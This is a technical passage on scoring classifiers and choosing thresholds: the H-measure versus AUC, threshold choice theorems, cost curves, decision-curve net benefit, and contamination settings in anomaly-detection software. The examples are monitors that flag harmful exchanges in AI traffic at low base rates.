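H is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Hand recommends that researchers choose a distribution that suits their problem and also report H for a standard one, so that others can compare results. The standard was originally the Beta(2,2) distribution, which Hand admits is an arbitrary choice. It peaks where the two mistakes are equally serious and falls to zero at the extremes.

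H and AUC can disagree about which of two classifiers is better. Hand compared two simple classifiers fitted to data on bank customers, one using personal details such as age and number of children, and the other using the customer's home value and regular payments. The second had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both were barely better than chance and the differences are small, so the example doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

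The original standard proved unsuitable for rare classes. Researchers had contacted Hand and Anagnostopoulos about datasets in which one class made up only 2.4% or 0.032% of the items. If harm is that rare and a miss costs no more than a false alarm, an operator loses very little by never flagging anything. In credit card fraud, a false alarm may cost little more than a phone call, but a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore proposed a new standard that depends on the base rate. In the notation used here, it is

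c ~ Beta(2 − π, 1 + π)

This distribution peaks at c = 1 − π, where the total loss from missing every harmful item equals the total loss from flagging every harmless one. With equal classes it becomes Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is slightly flatter than the old standard, although the paper says the two coincide.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the new standard distribution peaks at a cost ratio of 9,999 to 1, but it is very wide, and a quarter of it lies where a false alarm is worse than a miss. The monitor with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1% is useful only at cost ratios of at least 111 to 1. The new standard puts about 1.8% of its weight on such ratios, compared with 0.02% for the old one. If this is the monitor's only threshold, its H is about 0.01 at this base rate, but about 0.82 when half the items are harmful. H, unlike AUC, therefore reflects how rare harm is. But an operator who already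 knows that a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm would learn little from the standard version of H and should choose a narrower distribution.

*Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (Tatti, 2021) gives fast algorithms for updating both measures as labeled items arrive. Its example is a classifier that searches event logs for abnormal behavior in IT systems. Tatti also notes that both measures are for people who don't want to commit to a threshold. Once a threshold is set, a running count of correct and incorrect decisions is enough.

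### Threshold choice methods

Flach and colleagues rejected the fourth premise because many users of a classifier do not know how to find the threshold with the lowest loss, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be best on the next. They therefore calculated the expected loss with thresholds that need not be optimal.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri developed this reply into a general theory in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012). The theory's central idea is the threshold choice method, a rule that turns what the operator knows about costs and base rates into a threshold. Scores alone do not determine which items to flag, so they have no expected loss until someone specifies such a rule.

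Another version of the work, *Threshold Choice Methods* (2018), begins with an example comparing two models. Model A is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent of each other, and has an AUC of 0.79. Model B is a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67. The table gives their average losses when every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. These losses are twice those in the formula above, so that the loss equals the ordinary error rate when costs are equal.

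| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes (model A) | Decision tree (model B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score that matches c, treating scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the flag rate equals c | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best threshold for each c | 0.095 | 0.209 |

The decision tree is better under the first two rules, and naive Bayes is better under the last two. Naive Bayes ranks the items better and so has the higher AUC. Choosing by AUC would therefore have been right only for the last two rules. The naive Bayes scores are poor estimates of probability, and at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the classifier is wrong more often than a coin toss. An operator who uses only the order of the scores avoids this problem.

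The figures for the best threshold are an optimistic limit, because they hold only if the operator always finds the ideal threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that thresholds tuned on one dataset may not be optimal on another, even if the first is large.

### The theorems

Each rule has a familiar metric that gives its expected loss, again with all values of c equally likely. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, whose average loss is the error rate. Never flagging anything is also a fixed rule, and its average loss is π because the only errors are the missed harmful items.

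Under another rule, the operator treats the scores as probabilities and flags an item when its estimated probability of harm, q, is above 1 − c. The average loss is then the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). This is because the operator misses a harmful item when c is below 1 − q, at a cost of 2c, which averages (1 − q)² over all values of c. The operator flags a harmless item when c is above 1 − q, at a cost of 2(1 − c), which averages q². If the probabilities are accurate, this rule gives the best threshold for every c.

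AUC appears when the operator ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. Suppose the operator picks a flag rate at random, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The result is

average loss = π × (1 − π) × (1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/2

Picking a flag rate at random is equivalent to setting the threshold at the score of a random item. With probability π that item is harmful, in which case the expected TPR is 1/2 and the expected FPR is 1 − AUC. Otherwise the item is harmless, so the expected TPR is AUC and the expected FPR is 1/2. Combining the two cases gives

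expected TPR = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC

expected FPR = (1 − π)/2 + π × (1 − AUC)

The threshold doesn't depend on c, so the average loss is again the error rate, π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR. Substituting the two expected values gives the theorem.

Flach and colleagues found the same result in 2011. They use the same distribution of thresholds as Hand, in which each item's score is equally likely to be the threshold. Hand assumes that every threshold is the best one for the costs that apply, which forces the distribution of costs to vary with the classifier. If the costs and the threshold are independent, the same distribution of costs can be used for all classifiers, and Hand's objection no longer applies.

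The last rule sets the flag rate equal to c, so that the operator flags more when misses are worse. This gives

average loss = π × (1 − π) × (1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/3

The flag rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Setting this equal to c simplifies the loss at each c to 2 × [c × π − c² + (1 − π) × FPR]. The first two terms do not depend on the monitor, and they average π − 2/3. The average of the remaining term depends only on the average FPR over all flag rates, which is the expected FPR in the previous proof. Adding the two averages gives the formula above. Compared with a random flag rate, using c to choose the rate lowers the average loss by 1/6, whatever the AUC.

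Setting the flag rate equal to c has the same effect as spacing the scores evenly from 0 to 1 and treating them as probabilities. With evenly spaced scores, the Brier score is therefore a linear function of AUC. Using this rule also means assuming that an item in the middle of the ranking has a 50% chance of being harmful, even in traffic where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful.

### The theorems at a base rate of 1 in 10,000

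When harm is rare, π × (1 − π) is almost equal to π, so AUC has very little influence on either formula. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the average losses are:

| AUC | Flag rate chosen at random | Flag rate equal to c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.49994 | 0.33327 |
| 0.95 | 0.49991 | 0.33324 |
| 1.00 | 0.49990 | 0.33323 |

Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the loss by about 0.00003 under either rule. An operator who never flags anything has an average loss of 0.0001, thousands of times lower than a perfect monitor's loss under these rules.

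The improvement of 0.00003 is 30% of 0.0001, the loss from missing every harmful item. But false alarms make up nearly all of the average loss. If every flag rate is equally likely, the operator flags half the traffic on average, or 5 million exchanges a day in a service that handles 10 million. Almost all flagged items are harmless at any flag rate, so the loss is about equal to the flag rate. Flag rates up to 1% have 1% of the weight but contribute only about 0.01% of the average loss.

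Most operators could use only these low flag rates, and AUC gives them little weight, as with monitors A and C in the previous section. If a developer raised a monitor's TPR from 0 to 100% at every FPR below 0.1%, without changing the rest of the curve, its AUC would rise by at most 0.001. The average loss under either rule would fall by at most 0.0000002.

Setting the flag rate equal to c does not help, because misses are usually much worse than false alarms when harm is rare. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this rule flags 99% of all traffic, while a perfect monitor would flag only 0.01%.

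Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also derive versions of the theorems in which the base rate disappears. These use the skew, a number that combines the cost proportion with the base rate:

skew = c × π / [c × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)]

If all skews are equally likely and the operator calculates flag rates as if half the items were harmful, the average loss for a random flag rate is (1 − 2 × AUC)/4 + 1/2. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.95 then lowers the loss by 0.075, which looks much more important. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, treating all skews as equally likely means assuming an even chance that a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. The average also still includes thresholds that no operator would choose. With an AUC of 0.95, the average FPR is 27.5%, or about 2.7 million false alarms a day in the same service.

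### What each side has right

Hand is right that the relative cost of mistakes should not depend on which monitor is under test. When an operator knows the costs, has accurate probabilities and can set the best threshold, AUC averages the resulting losses differently for different monitors. The minimum loss at the actual costs, or an H-measure with a realistic distribution of costs, would be a better basis for comparison.

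Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are right that few operators are in this position. Their example with naive Bayes and the decision tree also shows a risk that H does not cover. H is calculated using the best threshold for every cost, so a monitor that ranks cases well will score well on H even if the operator will use a default threshold that suits the monitor's scores badly. The fraud-screening service in the first section had this kind of fault.

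The reply makes AUC a consistent measure of expected loss, but only for an operator who is as likely to flag nearly everything as nearly nothing. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC is coherent for screening, where resources allow a close look at only a certain share of the items, so the probability threshold can reasonably differ between classifiers. But they consider it unrealistic to treat every share as equally likely, and this objection is very strong for AI monitors. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers already knows roughly what share of the traffic they can check. As Hand and Anagnostopoulos point out, that share determines the threshold for each classifier, and the operator can count the correct and incorrect decisions at that threshold.

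## Which threshold rules need the base rate

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can set a threshold without knowing how much of the traffic is harmful. An operator who wants the lowest expected cost cannot. Four common aims lead to four rules, and they differ in what the operator has to know:

| Rule | What the operator must know | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize expected cost | Base rate, relative cost of the two mistakes, score distributions of both groups | Nothing, if the inputs are right |
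| Reach a target precision | Base rate, TPR and FPR at each threshold | Nothing, if the inputs are right |
| Keep the FPR within a false-alarm budget | Scores of harmless items | Precision and the amount of missed harm |
| Flag a fixed share of the traffic | Scores of current traffic, without labels | Precision and the amount of missed harm |

The next table shows the results of applying the rules to the monitor from the first section, which has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. We assume that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Each cell gives the TPR, then the precision.

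| Rule | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 96%, 2.6% | 88%, 1.2% | 70%, 0.7% |
| Precision of 10% | 88%, 10% | 64%, 10% | 35%, 10% |
| FPR of 0.1% | 70%, 41% | 70%, 6.5% | 70%, 0.7% |
| Flag rate of 0.1% | 60%, 60% | 69%, 6.9% | 70%, 0.7% |

### Minimizing expected cost

As the previous section showed, flagging an item is the cheaper choice when its probability of harm, q, is high enough for the relative cost of the two mistakes. With C_miss and C_false for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the condition is

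q / (1 − q) > C_false / C_miss

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, L(s), which is how much more often harmful items get that score than harmless ones do:

q / (1 − q) = π / (1 − π) × L(s)

Substituting this into the inequality gives the rule:

flag if L(s) > (1 − π) / π × C_false / C_miss

If L(s) rises with the score, this amounts to a threshold on the score. L(s) is the likelihood ratio at a single score, while TPR divided by FPR covers everything above the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the example monitor's TPR is 90 times its FPR, but an item exactly at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 6.6.

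If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off changes tenfold with each tenfold change in the base rate. The last two columns are for 10 million exchanges a day.

| Base rate | Cut-off for L(s) | FPR | TPR | False alarms a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 356,000 | 356 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 0.73% | 87.8% | 73,000 | 122 |
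| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 0.10% | 70.1% | 10,300 | 30 |

In every row, an item at the threshold has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. That chance depends only on the costs, but the score that corresponds to it depends on the base rate.

The cut-off is also a slope on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly flags more harmful items, which raises the TPR, and more harmless ones, which raises the FPR. The increase in TPR divided by the increase in FPR is L(s), so L(s) is the slope of the curve at that threshold. Expected cost is lowest where this slope equals the cut-off. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, reach the same result by drawing straight lines through operating points with equal expected cost. In their example, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 5 to 1. The lines have a slope of 5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad,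 and 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad.

When the cut-off slope is steep, the best point is near the left end of the curve, and sometimes at the very end. Monitor C from the section on AUC has a curve with a slope of 10 up to an FPR of 10%, and is flat after that. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the cut-off is about 1, so C should run at an FPR of 10%, where it catches everything. At 1 in 100,000, the cut-off is about 100. No part of C's curve is that steep, so the best choice is never to flag anything.

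Some threshold rules don't use the base rate but still imply one. Youden's index picks the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) notes that this gives the miss rate and the FPR equal weight. On a smooth ROC curve, the chosen threshold is where the slope is 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that threshold minimizes expected harm only if a miss is 9,999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

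### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

Many classifiers return a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. If that probability is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the items given a probability of 0.3 are in fact harmful, the operator can compare it directly with the 1 in 1,001 above. But a probability that is calibrated at one base rate is wrong at another. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for the correction. In terms of odds, with b for the base rate in the training data and p for the original probability, it is

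new odds = p / (1 − p) × [π / (1 − π)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The proof relies on L(s) staying the same under label shift. Dividing the original posterior odds by the old prior odds gives L(s), and multiplying L(s) by the new prior odds gives the new posterior odds.

Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges gives an exchange a 99% probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. Correcting for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 changes the odds to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. That is well above the threshold of 1 in 1,001, so the operator should flag the exchange. The odds cut-offs of 1, 10 and 100 correspond to uncorrected probabilities of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99.

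If the operator compared the uncorrected probabilities with 1 in 1,001, the example monitor would flag 54% of harmless exchanges, or about 5.4 million a day.

The correction never changes the order of the items, so AUC is the same with or without it. But AUC can partly check the assumption of label shift, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out. If a monitor's AUC on real traffic differs from its AUC on the test data by more than chance would explain, something other than the base rate has changed.

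The original probabilities also have to be calibrated at the old base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibration first. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank items well but give poor probabilities.

### Reaching a target precision

Precision depends on the base rate through Bayes' rule, so a target precision p requires

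TPR / FPR ≥ p / (1 − p) × (1 − π) / π

To reach 10% precision, a monitor needs a TPR 111 times its FPR at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and 11,111 times its FPR at 1 in 100,000. The example monitor can reach both ratios, but its TPR falls from 88% at the first to 35% at the second. Some monitors cannot reach the target at any threshold. Monitor C's TPR is never more than ten times its FPR, so its precision stays below 10% unless at least 1.1% of the traffic is harmful.

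An operator who sets the threshold for the wrong base rate will miss the target precision by a wide margin. If the example monitor is set for a precision of 10% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and harm is ten times rarer than that, its precision will be 1.1%. Reviewers who label the flags will discover this and can move the threshold until the precision is right, without working out the base rate. But they have to wait for the flags to come in, and if harm is rare they need many flags to measure precision well.

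A precision target also ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Precision is an average over all flagged items, and those near the threshold are less likely to be harmful than that average. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a precision of 10%, an item exactly at the threshold has only a 1.8% chance of being harmful. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, any item with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful is worth flagging, so an operator who follows the target leaves many such items unflagged.

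### Fixing the FPR or the flag rate

The rule for a false-alarm budget, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman–Pearson criterion, is to choose the operating point with the highest TPR among those whose FPR is within the limit. For a single monitor, this is the lowest threshold the budget allows. The operator can find it using only a sample of harmless scores, although certifying a very low FPR takes a large sample. The operator can also estimate the TPR by testing the monitor on known harmful items, but still doesn't know how many harmful items it misses. At an FPR of 0.1%, the example monitor misses 30% of harmful exchanges at every base rate, which could be 30 a day or 3,000.

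A fixed flag rate requires even less information. The operator sorts recent traffic by score and sets the threshold so that the chosen share lies above it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rule of this kind when there is a fixed budget of money, time or another resource.

Whether a fixed flag rate makes sense depends on what happens after a flag. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent decisions from those that compete for a quota, such as who gets an intensive-care bed. When a monitor blocks responses automatically, its decisions are independent, because blocking one response does not stop it from blocking another. Human review has a quota, so an item's chance of review depends on how many others score higher.

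Provost and Fawcett point out that with a fixed quota, the best classifier can change when only the volume of cases changes. Suppose reviewers can check 10,000 exchanges a day. If there are 10 million exchanges a day, they can check 0.1% of them, and monitor A is better. If there are 100,000, they can check 10%, and monitor C is better.

### A sudden rise in misuse

Fixing the flag rate, unlike fixing the score, limits how many harmful exchanges a monitor can catch when misuse rises suddenly. Suppose the operator flags the top 0.1% of 10 million exchanges a day, or 10,000, and harmful exchanges rise from 1,000 to 20,000 a day. Even a perfect monitor could then catch only half of them. In general, when the flag rate is below the base rate, the TPR cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the base rate.

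| | Before the rise | After, flag rate fixed | After, score threshold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags | 10,000 | 10,000 | 23,100 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 690 | 9,040 | 13,800 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 310 | 10,960 | 6,200 |
| TPR | 69% | 45% | 69% |
| Precision | 7% | 90% | 60% |

With a fixed flag rate, the new harmful exchanges push the threshold up, and the example monitor's TPR drops from 69% to 45%. The number of flags stays the same, so to detect the drop the operator would have to notice that the threshold has risen or that reviewers are confirming most of the flags. An operator who looked only at precision would think the monitor had improved enormously, even though it now misses 35 times as many harmful exchanges.

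With a fixed score threshold, the TPR stays at 69% and the number of flags more than doubles. If flags lead to an automatic block, a fixed threshold is clearly better than a fixed flag rate. If the flags go to people who can check only 10,000 a day, they would find about 6,000 harmful exchanges by checking the 23,100 flags in random order, or 9,040 by starting with the highest scores, which is exactly as many as with the fixed flag rate. The operator would also see from the backlog that something had changed.

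A backlog can also grow without more misuse, because the FPR can rise when harmless users start doing something new, as it did when researchers moved thresholds from one collection of chatbot conversations to another. A fixed flag rate keeps such a rise from adding to reviewers' workload, but it does so by raising the threshold, which misses more harm. The labels on reviewed flags help distinguish the two causes, because precision rises if misuse has become more common and falls if harmless exchanges have begun to score higher.

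### Choosing a threshold when the base rate is uncertain

The next table gives the example monitor's total daily loss from misses and false alarms when the operator minimizes expected loss using the wrong base rate. A false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 1,000.

| Threshold | Cost if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Cost if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Cost if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 1 in 1,000 | 712,000 | 392,000 | 360,000 |
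| Best for 1 in 10,000 | 1,291,000 | 195,000 | 85,000 |
| Best for 1 in 100,000 | 2,999,000 | 309,000 | 40,000 |
| Never flag | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

An operator who sets the threshold for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100,000 pays 3.6 times as much as one with no monitor. An operator who sets it for 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 pays over 2 million more a day than with the best threshold, but still much less than without a monitor.

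One way to choose is to give each possible base rate a probability and minimize the average cost. For a fixed threshold, TPR and FPR are constants, so the average cost per item is

average cost = C_miss × E[π] × (1 − TPR) + C_false × (1 − E[π]) × FPR

E[π] is the mean of the possible base rates. The formula uses nothing else about their distribution, so the operator can put the mean into the cut-off rule and ignore the spread.

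If the three base rates in the table are equally likely, their mean is 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700. This is almost four times the middle base rate because the highest one contributes most of the mean. The cut-off is then 2.7, which gives an FPR of 1.9%, a TPR of 93.7% and an average cost of 422,000 a day. The three thresholds in the table have average costs of at least 488,000 a day.

The upper end of the base rate's plausible range is especially important. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking experts for a lower and an upper bound on the base rate and treating the log odds as uniform between them, so that each factor of ten gets about the same weight. With bounds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the mean base rate is about 1 in 4,650. Raising the upper bound to 1 in 100 raises the mean to about 1 in 690. An operator who can't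 rule out a high base rate should therefore set a fairly low threshold, even if a much lower base rate is more likely.

An operator who doesn't want to assign probabilities to base rates can use a minimax rule, which minimizes the worst-case expected loss. At a fixed threshold, expected loss changes linearly with the base rate, so the worst case is always at one end of the range of possible base rates. If that range runs from 0 to 1, the expected loss per item is C_false × FPR at a base rate of 0 and C_miss × (1 − TPR) at a base rate of 1, and the minimax threshold makes the two equal. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls this an equalizer rule.

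For the example monitor, the equalizer rule gives an FPR of 40%, or about 4 million false alarms a day. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes that the minimax rule is the best rule for the least favorable base rate, the one at which even the best threshold has the highest expected loss. The FPR is so high because that base rate is about 21% here, so the operator would be acting as if a fifth of all traffic were harmful.

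Minimax works better when the range of possible base rates is limited. If the base rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the minimax threshold is the best one for 1 in 1,000, and it caps the daily cost at 712,000. But at the low end of the range, this threshold does worse than having no monitor, so minimax suits an operator who fears a surge much more than a long period of false alarms.

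### Cost curves

Instead of settling on a base rate, an operator can plot the cost for all of them. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, do this with the skew, x, on the horizontal axis. This is the cost of missing all the harm as a share of the cost of getting everything wrong. The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the same total:

y = (1 − TPR) × x + FPR × (1 − x)

Each threshold is a straight line that starts at its FPR on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. The best threshold at each x is the one with the lowest line, and these lowest segments together form the cost curve of a monitor whose operator always picks the best threshold. A threshold is useful only where its line is below both the line for never flagging, which rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything, which falls from 1 to 0.

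The plot can show that an operator doesn't need the exact base rate to choose between monitors. Suppose monitor A's threshold catches 60% of the harm without false alarms, and C's catches all of it at an FPR of 10%. Their lines are y = 0.4x and y = 0.1 × (1 − x), which cross at x = 0.2. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the crossing corresponds to a base rate of about 1 in 4,000. C has the lower expected loss above that rate, and A does below it. An operator who is sure that harm is rarer than 1 in 4,000 can therefore choose A without knowing how much rarer. Neither AUC nor an average over all base rates would show this crossover.

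Drummond and Holte also stress that the base rate that matters is the one in deployment, which can differ from the shares of positives in the training and test data. For example, a commonly used dataset of DNA sequences has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the ratio in actual DNA is more like 1 to 20. They also found that researchers can easily test a classifier under conditions where it is useless. When they approximately reproduced a published experiment that used misclassification cost ratios up to 10 to 1, putting every item in the same class led to lower costs than any of the trained classifiers at ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1.

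The linear axis makes low base rates hard to compare. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, every base rate up to 1 in 1,000 falls in the leftmost 1% of the plot. A logarithmic axis would spread these base rates out.

### Net benefit

Medicine has a closely related method. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, evaluate a prediction model by the consequences of acting on it. Their measure, net benefit, counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after converting them to the same unit. In the notation used here it is

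net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t / (1 − t)

The threshold probability t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The doctor's t is 10%, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. If 10% of the men have such a cancer, a test with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10% has a net benefit of 0.03, which is equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

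The factor t / (1 − t) equals C_false / C_miss, and net benefit is the base rate minus the expected cost divided by C_miss. It therefore favors the same threshold as the cost rule. Its advantage is that the result is easier to interpret. For 10 million exchanges, with a miss 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the monitor with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1% has these net benefits:

| Base rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms divided by 1,000 | Net benefit, in harmful exchanges caught |
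|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 8,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 100 | −10 |

At 1 in 100,000, this threshold is slightly worse than never flagging anything, even though the monitor's AUC is about 0.995.

Decision curves usually plot net benefit against t for a single base rate, because doctors and patients differ in how they weigh the two mistakes. Millard and colleagues assume that deployment has the same share of positives as the test data, which they consider reasonable for a model tested on a representative sample of the population where doctors will use it. Monitor test sets are rarely representative. On a balanced test set with the same weights on the two mistakes, flagging everything would have a higher net benefit (0.4995) than using the monitor (0.45). In traffic where 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, flagging everything would be much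 worse than doing nothing. Plotting net benefit against the base rate, with the weights fixed, is therefore more useful for monitors.

Unlike AUC, a decision curve also reveals badly calibrated probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of the prostate model by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and might refuse a biopsy. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve that uses the best threshold for each t. The gap between the curves is the benefit that recalibration alone could add. A monitor not corrected for the deployment base rate would show such a gap.

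### When the mean base rate is not enough

The result that only the mean matters requires the total cost to be a linear function of the base rate and the threshold to stay fixed. Limited review capacity violates the first condition. Suppose the number of harmful exchanges is equally likely to be 1,000 or 20,000 a day, as before and after the sudden rise described above, for a mean of 10,500. If the operator fixes the threshold score and can act on every flag, the monitor catches 69% of them, which is 690 or 13,800. The average is about 7,250, the same number it would catch if there were always 10,500.

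If reviewers can check only the 10,000 highest-scoring exchanges each day, they find 690 harmful ones on a quiet day and 9,040 on a busy day, an average of about 4,870. With the same mean but a steady 10,500 harmful exchanges a day, they would find about 6,240. They find 22% fewer when the rate varies because they can't use the spare capacity from quiet days on busy ones. An operator planning review capacity therefore needs to know how high the base rate might go and how often.

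The second condition fails when the operator can change the threshold after learning more about the base rate. Provost and Fawcett note that the amount of fraud changes monthly. They propose keeping every classifier that could be best under some conditions and choosing among them once the conditions are known. Flores and colleagues likewise assume that the decision rule adapts to each base rate they average over, although they acknowledge that deployment base rates may be uncertain or drift.

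Adapting the threshold to the base rate helps because the cost of the best threshold is a concave function of the base rate, while the cost of any fixed threshold is a straight line, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains. The average of a concave function is never higher than its value at the mean, and the gap usually grows as the possible base rates spread out. In the example with three equally likely base rates, the best fixed threshold costs 422,000 a day on average. If the operator always knew the current base rate and reset the threshold to match, the average would fall to 316,000. No method of estimating the base rate could save this operator more than that difference, which is about 25%.

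## The contamination ratio in anomaly detection

Anomaly-detection software often takes the contamination ratio as an input from the user. In the standard, unsupervised setting, the user has no labels to calculate it from. The user has only a collection of mostly normal items with a few anomalies, and a detector that scores each item by how unusual it looks.

A simple detector scores an item by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. Isolation forest, another common detector, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate an item from the rest. Unusual items need few splits. Both methods rank the items, and the contamination ratio determines how many to flag. With n items and a ratio of π, the usual rule is to flag the π × n items with the highest scores. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), which presents a new detector, includes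 this rule in its definition of the task, under which the top π × n scores should belong to the anomalies.

This rule is the fixed flag rate from the previous section, set equal to the base rate. When the ratio is correct, a perfect ranking produces no mistakes. If the ranking is imperfect, each false alarm uses a flag that would otherwise have gone to an anomaly, so the number of misses equals the number of false alarms and precision equals the TPR.

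A detector given the correct contamination ratio can still flag only normal items. Zimek (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, gives the example of a dataset with 10 anomalies and a million normal items, in which a detector ranks the anomalies 11th to 20th and has an AUC of 0.99999. If the user supplies the true ratio, the detector flags the top 10 items, all of which are normal, whereas doubling the ratio catches all 10 anomalies at 50% precision.

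### Default settings in software

PyOD is a Python library of anomaly detectors. According to its *API CheatSheet*, the detectors share a contamination setting, which ranges from 0 to 0.5 and defaults to 0.1. When the user fits a detector, PyOD sets the threshold so that this share of the training items lies above it. With the default, a detector fitted to one day's 10 million exchanges on the service would flag a million of them. If 1,000 were harmful and the ranking were perfect, 999,000 of the flags would still be false alarms. The detector would also flag a million if none of the exchanges were harmful.

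PyOD then applies the same score threshold to new data, so the contamination setting fixes the flag rate only on the training data. A later rise in misuse can still increase the number of flags.

Scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, has a different default for isolation forest. Its documentation for *IsolationForest* gives the default as "auto", which replaced 0.1 in version 0.22. With "auto", the user doesn't have to supply a ratio. The threshold is a fixed score of 0.5, taken from the original paper on the method, on a scale where normal items should score near 0 and anomalies near 1. The number of flags then depends on the distribution of the scores, and the rule doesn't control the FPR or the precision. If the user does supply a ratio, scikit-learn sets the threshold from the training scores, as PyOD does.

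Users often have no good value to enter for the contamination ratio. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, note that security teams rarely know it. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used isolation forest to look for wrong labels in a dataset of apps. The usual way to estimate the ratio is to label some of the data, but here the researchers doubted the labels. They could not justify any single ratio, so they reported results for a range. Someone who has to act on the flags must still pick one value.

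### How benchmarks score detectors

The main benchmarks avoid the problem by scoring the ranking. Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016), in the study on which Zimek's talk was based, compared 12 detectors that use nearest neighbors on 23 datasets. Their measures include AUC, average precision (a way of calculating AUPRC) and precision at n, which is the share of anomalies among the n highest-scoring items. They also report the maximum F1. F1 combines precision and TPR in one number:

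F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The maximum F1 is the F1 score at the best possible threshold, which the researchers can find only because they have labels. On their results pages, Campos and colleagues always chose a method's best result by AUC, which Zimek describes as the most common measure of success in the field.

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a larger benchmark, has the same emphasis. It evaluated 30 algorithms on 57 datasets by AUC and AUPRC. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than the rest. Researchers still use the collection. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, reports average results over the same 57 datasets.

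All these metrics require labels, as Zimek points out, so an operator cannot calculate even the AUC on unlabeled traffic. Zimek says practical use would need measures that work without labels, and in 2016 knew of only one paper describing such a procedure.

Anomalies are also much more common in the benchmarks than misuse is likely to be in AI traffic:

| Collection | Lowest share of anomalies | Highest share |
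|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | 0.2% (20 of 9,868) | 75% (147 of 195) |
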